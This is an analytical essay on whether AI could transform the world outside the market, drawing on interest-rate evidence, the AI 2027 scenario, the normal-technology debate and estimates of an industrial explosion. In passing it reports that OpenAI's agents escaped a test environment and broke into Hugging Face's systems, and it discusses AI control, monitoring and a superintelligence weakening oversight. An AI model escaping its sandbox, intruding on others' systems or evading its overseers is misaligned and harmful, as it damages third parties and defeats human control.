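| Chance of 10% growth | Real interest rate on a ten-year bond |
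|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

A one-in-five chance of explosive growth raises the interest rate by only 1.2 percentage points, and large government deficits or changes in central bank policy can raise it as much. The effect is small because a bond's price depends most on the futures in which its owner would really need the money, and most people would hardly need it if growth exploded.

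Looking at how rates change after news about AI avoids some of these problems. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. We would expect them to rise if the releases had made investors more confident of explosive growth. Investors may have lowered their growth forecasts, or they may have come to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. The sample is small and ends before the models of 2026.

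Investors could also be wrong. They have underestimated AI before, as Anthropic's sales have repeatedly shown. An investor who expects an explosion can bet on higher interest rates, but the payoff would take years to arrive and would come when money mattered less. Such investors therefore have less incentive than usual to correct the market.

Low real interest rates are consistent with very high prices for AI companies if investors expect AI to be extremely profitable without transforming the growth of the whole economy. That is close to Moll and Imas's position. If investors came to expect much faster growth, interest rates would rise and make the AI boom more expensive to finance. The increase might be harder on power stations than on the data centres that depend on them, because power stations are financed with longer loans. If the rate rose from 7 to 15 percent, the yearly payment on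 a five-year, $100 billion loan for chips would rise from about $24 billion to $30 billion. The payment on a 30-year loan of the same size for power stations would nearly double, from about $8 billion to $15 billion.

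## Could AI transform the world without passing through the market?

Interest rates, growth statistics and surveys of firms measure AI's effects on the ordinary economy. People who expect a singularity can reply that the important events will happen outside it. An AI laboratory can use its own models without waiting for hospitals and insurers to reorganise. It needs enough money to run its computers, which some eager customers and patient investors can supply. If its research gets far ahead of everyone else's, its AI could matter through cyberattacks, weapons or scientific discoveries years before it affects economic output. Slow adoption and weak links would then delay the benefits of AI without limiting its power.

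### The laboratory as its own customer

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) depends on this route. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its models above all to speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. In January 2027, its newest model can triple the pace. Over that year, its models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this roughly their median guess, but think it could happen up to five times slower or faster.

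In the scenario, the rest of the economy lags far behind. In late 2026, junior programmers struggle to find work, and the Pentagon hires OpenBrain but is slow to fit AI into its bureaucracy. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that laboratories would adopt AI faster because they face little regulation, are unusually skilled at using AI, and can use a new model immediately.

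The real speed-up has so far been close to the one imagined for OpenBrain. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. On the rough figures used earlier, better algorithms now add about 22 points a year to Anthropic's capability score and would add 10 without AI's help, so AI makes algorithmic progress about 2.2 times as fast. OpenBrain passes a factor of 2 at around the same date. METR's estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be much lower, and Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their own forecast far less grounded after 2026.

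Even a laboratory with no customers has to wait for its experiments. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that progress could still speed up. About half of the progress in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if automated researchers speed up that half tenfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, AI still improves five times as fast. Sceptics answer that finding better algorithms takes computing power too. How well extra researchers can make up for missing chips remains unsettled.

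Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that research would eventually run into limits. In one of their examples, the cost of training a given model halves every year until AI makes research 100 times as fast. It then halves every 3.65 days, but only five to ten times before progress levels off, so it falls by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000 in 18 to 37 days. Diminishing returns would limit the size of the jump, but firms, regulators and rivals would have almost no time to respond to it.

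The scenario still relies heavily on sales. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in revenue in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so sales would cover seven eighths of its computing costs. The revenue forecast was a good one, since Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

However, an AI lab does not need wide adoption yet. Programmers and a few very large customers can fund its research for now, even if most other firms see little effect from AI. If computing bills keep growing at their present pace, they will be too large for these customers to cover within a few years.

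### Power before output

A technology can change the world without adding much to output. The first atomic bombs had no private buyers, but they altered relations between states at once. The AI Futures Project argues that governments are also early users of AI, citing a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used it daily or several times a week. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. That is about a thousandth of the department's annual budget, so the contracts are better evidence of interest in AI than of dependence on it.

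The group also mentions press reports that AI may have supplied the formula for Donald Trump's tariffs of April 2025, which the government denies. If the reports were right, a single conversation with a chatbot affected trade worth trillions of dollars. Hours of use would be a very poor measure of that kind of influence.

The clearest case of AI causing harm without being adopted came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had not bought the agents and no OpenAI customer had sent them, so surveys of how firms use AI could not have detected the risk.

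The incident happened while OpenAI was still testing, which is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They could reply that an agent is deployed as soon as it can reach other people's computers. But then a laboratory's internal tests count as deployments that society has to control, and ordinary buyers have no say in those tests.

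The intrusion is much stronger evidence that AI can do damage without passing through the market than that it can take over production or government that way. Human hackers break into companies too, and the attack became public within the month. An attacker needs only one weak link, as Jones pointed out, but building a vaccine factory or winning a war requires thousands of things to go right.

Laboratories also have models that the public cannot use. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and part of the acceleration at Anthropic appears only in its unreleased models. Governments can also restrict access. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) mentions that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the United States temporarily put export controls on it. Market data can therefore understate what AI can already do. A laboratory may keep using a model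 it would not sell for its own research, and outsiders may hear about a breakthrough late.

But restricted releases also show some of the limits. GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly on tests of whether it does what people want, which is as much a problem in research as in commercial use. A model that isn't sold also earns nothing to help fund the next one. And the controls on Fable 5 came quickly, which is evidence that governments can act without years of delay.

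### Limits inside and outside the machine

*Lab vs. Life*, the outside analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reduces their view to the prediction that there is no fast path to an AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and the choice to keep people in charge even when leaving them out is tempting. Neither holds in *AI 2027*, where a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation and people soon let it act with less and less supervision.

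The AI Futures Project says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about recursive self-improvement, which it expects to begin two to ten years after its 2025 reply. It does not predict a sudden break, since even extremely fast growth is continuous. The group expects that once a laboratory has superintelligence, it will remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It concedes that AI will face more barriers in industry, with its robots and factories, than in office work.

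Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Improving an algorithm does not enrol patients in a drug trial or give an agent authority over a bank's payments. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but have far more power, because they have better tools and institutions.

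They add that these limits *should* be external, and describe their framework as a prescription as much as a prediction. This dual role makes the framework harder to test. If governments gave AI agents control of important systems and disaster followed, the prediction would have failed, but the disaster would strengthen the case for the prescription.

Some external limits are also easier to remove than others. An official can grant a permit with a signature, but a drug trial needs patients no matter how capable its designer is. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Getting a rule waived may not require such persuasion, because a minister who wants cheap energy or fears that China will get ahead has his own reasons to waive it.

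The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI ability should stop near the human level. It argues that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have taken professional pundits for the limit of political forecasting, but superforecasters later beat the pundits. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed biological limit. Better tools help people too, they say, so the fair comparison is between an AI and a trained team that also uses AI. This is a good reply as long as the people add something to what the AI would do alone.

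The two sides also disagree about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI through audits, monitoring and restricted permissions, without first solving *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's behaviour match human intentions. They say such control does not seem particularly hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that these measures are valuable while AI is near the human level, but compares a hostile superintelligence to a foreign spy agency. An ordinary firm can rely on passwords and spam filters, but an intelligence service must also worry about whether its own staff are loyal.

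The Hugging Face intrusion counts against the more confident version of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. OpenAI is among the most expert users of AI, and its controls failed against agents that were not superintelligent. Better controls might have stopped them, so the incident does not show that control is impossible.

### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that when AI takes over one part of research, another part will hold up the rest, and that firms will hand over tasks gradually as they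 come to trust the results. But if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, even Narayanan and Kapoor think things "would not be normal at all".

The remaining dispute is largely about whether a laboratory can build strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor define strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and they think reaching it requires feedback from the real world. Reed takes a similar position in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will be enough. When they signed the statement, three of its authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than the dates they gave when they published the scenario.

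Both sides thought the world of early 2029 would probably look much like that of 2025. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also expected that AI would not yet be able to discover new science independently. OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 make that last prediction look doubtful, although people chose the problems and mathematics needs no experiments. If the results count as independent discovery, both sides underestimated what a laboratory can achieve with little outside feedback. That is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument depends on the need for such feedback.

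The statement also warns that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and calls for information about capabilities and safety incidents to flow quickly out of the companies. A model that a company uses only internally has no sales, so sales figures cannot provide this information. Checks like METR's at Anthropic could provide it if companies let the evaluators publish more of their findings.

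### Robots that build robots

Secret research and cyberattacks would leave most physical work undone. *The industrial explosion*, a paper from Forethought, describes how AI could transform that work too. At first, AI would direct human labour. An untrained person might repair a pump while an AI watches through a camera and explains each step. The paper argues that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Over five years, that would mean growth of 58 percent a year. That is a lot to expect from better instructions, since people would still need machines and materials.

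Robots then replace the human workers and build more robot factories. In a third stage, manufacturers would assemble products with atomic precision, which today's industry cannot do.

Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the robot stage could go. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do but never becomes superintelligent, and that no other technology improves. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

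The aim is to estimate how quickly a set of machines could copy itself. Suppose robots, factories and power stations worth 100 produce 110 worth of new ones in a year, and 10 of that replaces what has worn out. The stock then doubles in a year. Robots could staff the new factories. Today there would be nobody to staff them, so building them would be pointless, and people instead consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

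| Binder's assumptions | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| All output goes into more machines | About a year |
| The same, allowing for construction time | Well under two years |
| Half of output goes into more machines | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years |
| Starting from today's economy | Several years for the first doubling |

These rates are higher than the simple growth formula suggests. With 40 cents of yearly output per dollar of capital and 5 percent depreciation, an economy that saved everything would grow by 35 percent a year and double in a little over two years. Binder's machine economy probably grows faster largely because it builds few homes or offices, which tie up a lot of capital.

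His robots are also cheap. A $30,000 machine that works around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks, not counting electricity, repairs and computing. If the robot worked at half a person's speed and cost $10 an hour to run, it would save only $5 an hour and take more than eight months to pay for itself, which most factories would still consider an excellent investment.

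Binder calculates that if people still have to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone displaced from the other tasks could help with that one. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that limit in a little over four years, by which time he expects AI to have taken over the remaining tasks. He doesn't see minerals as a serious constraint either, since mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, although cheap oil would run out.

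Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about whether suitable AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few years' delay matters a lot in a ten-year forecast. He also says that current systems are not close to the AI he assumes, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

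Much shorter doubling times are possible in principle. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output that doubles every week. At that rate, output would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks, so natural resources would soon run short. They also ask whether an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if it lost the race to build AGI.

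An industrial explosion would begin in the market, because someone would have to order the first robot factories and wait years for a return. Binder expects investors to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive, and factories might employ more people. Later, the robot economy would need few outside customers, because it would mostly supply itself with steel, power and more robots. This partly answers the question of who would buy the output if workers lost their wages.

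Governments also have a military reason to pay for robot factories. In an economy that doubles every year, a rival with a two-year lead produces four times as much, including drones and shells. A state that feared such a rival could build the factories with tax money, whether or not they would ever make a profit. This is the most plausible way to bypass the market on a large scale, but it still requires power stations, mines and building sites that other countries can see.

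### Overwhelming AI without an explosion

Binder's argument doesn't require runaway improvement in AI. Williams (2026) makes a related distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, noting that each claim in the case for imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and scale. A person can accept the direction and doubt the speed.

Two days earlier, Smith (2026) had argued in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the speed of AI progress may matter less than people think. He points out that nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics since 2023 as an intelligence explosion. If progress merely continues at this rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He thinks even robotics looks solvable with today's kind of AI. This is the least certain part of his forecast, because robotics has not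 yet had anything like AI's success in mathematics.

Smith also doubts that slowing AI down would help much if an explosion is possible. Halving the rate of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and he does not believe anyone could stop progress completely. The AI Futures Project values extra time more, because people could use it to replace early safety measures with better ones. A five-year delay would be longer than ChatGPT has existed, so it could be worth more than Smith allows.

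Smith argues that output need not rise smoothly with capability. Firms usually adopt a technology once it becomes good enough to be worth the cost. Productivity in that use then rises quickly and soon levels off. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines, and writes that each invention creates "a whole bunch of little local Singularities".

AI's effect on growth depends on how many industries it transforms at once. Suppose that once AI is good enough to do an industry's work, that industry becomes 10 percent more productive each year for five years. If industries that produce 2 percent of output reach that point each year, then by the fifth year a tenth of the economy is improving, which adds about one percentage point to growth. If 20 percent reach it each year, the whole economy is improving by the fifth year, and growth is ten points higher until the gains run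 out. AI could be improving at the same steady rate in both cases. But if robots become good enough for building sites and hospitals ten years after AI can do office work, the gains will come in separate waves, and growth may never reach double digits.
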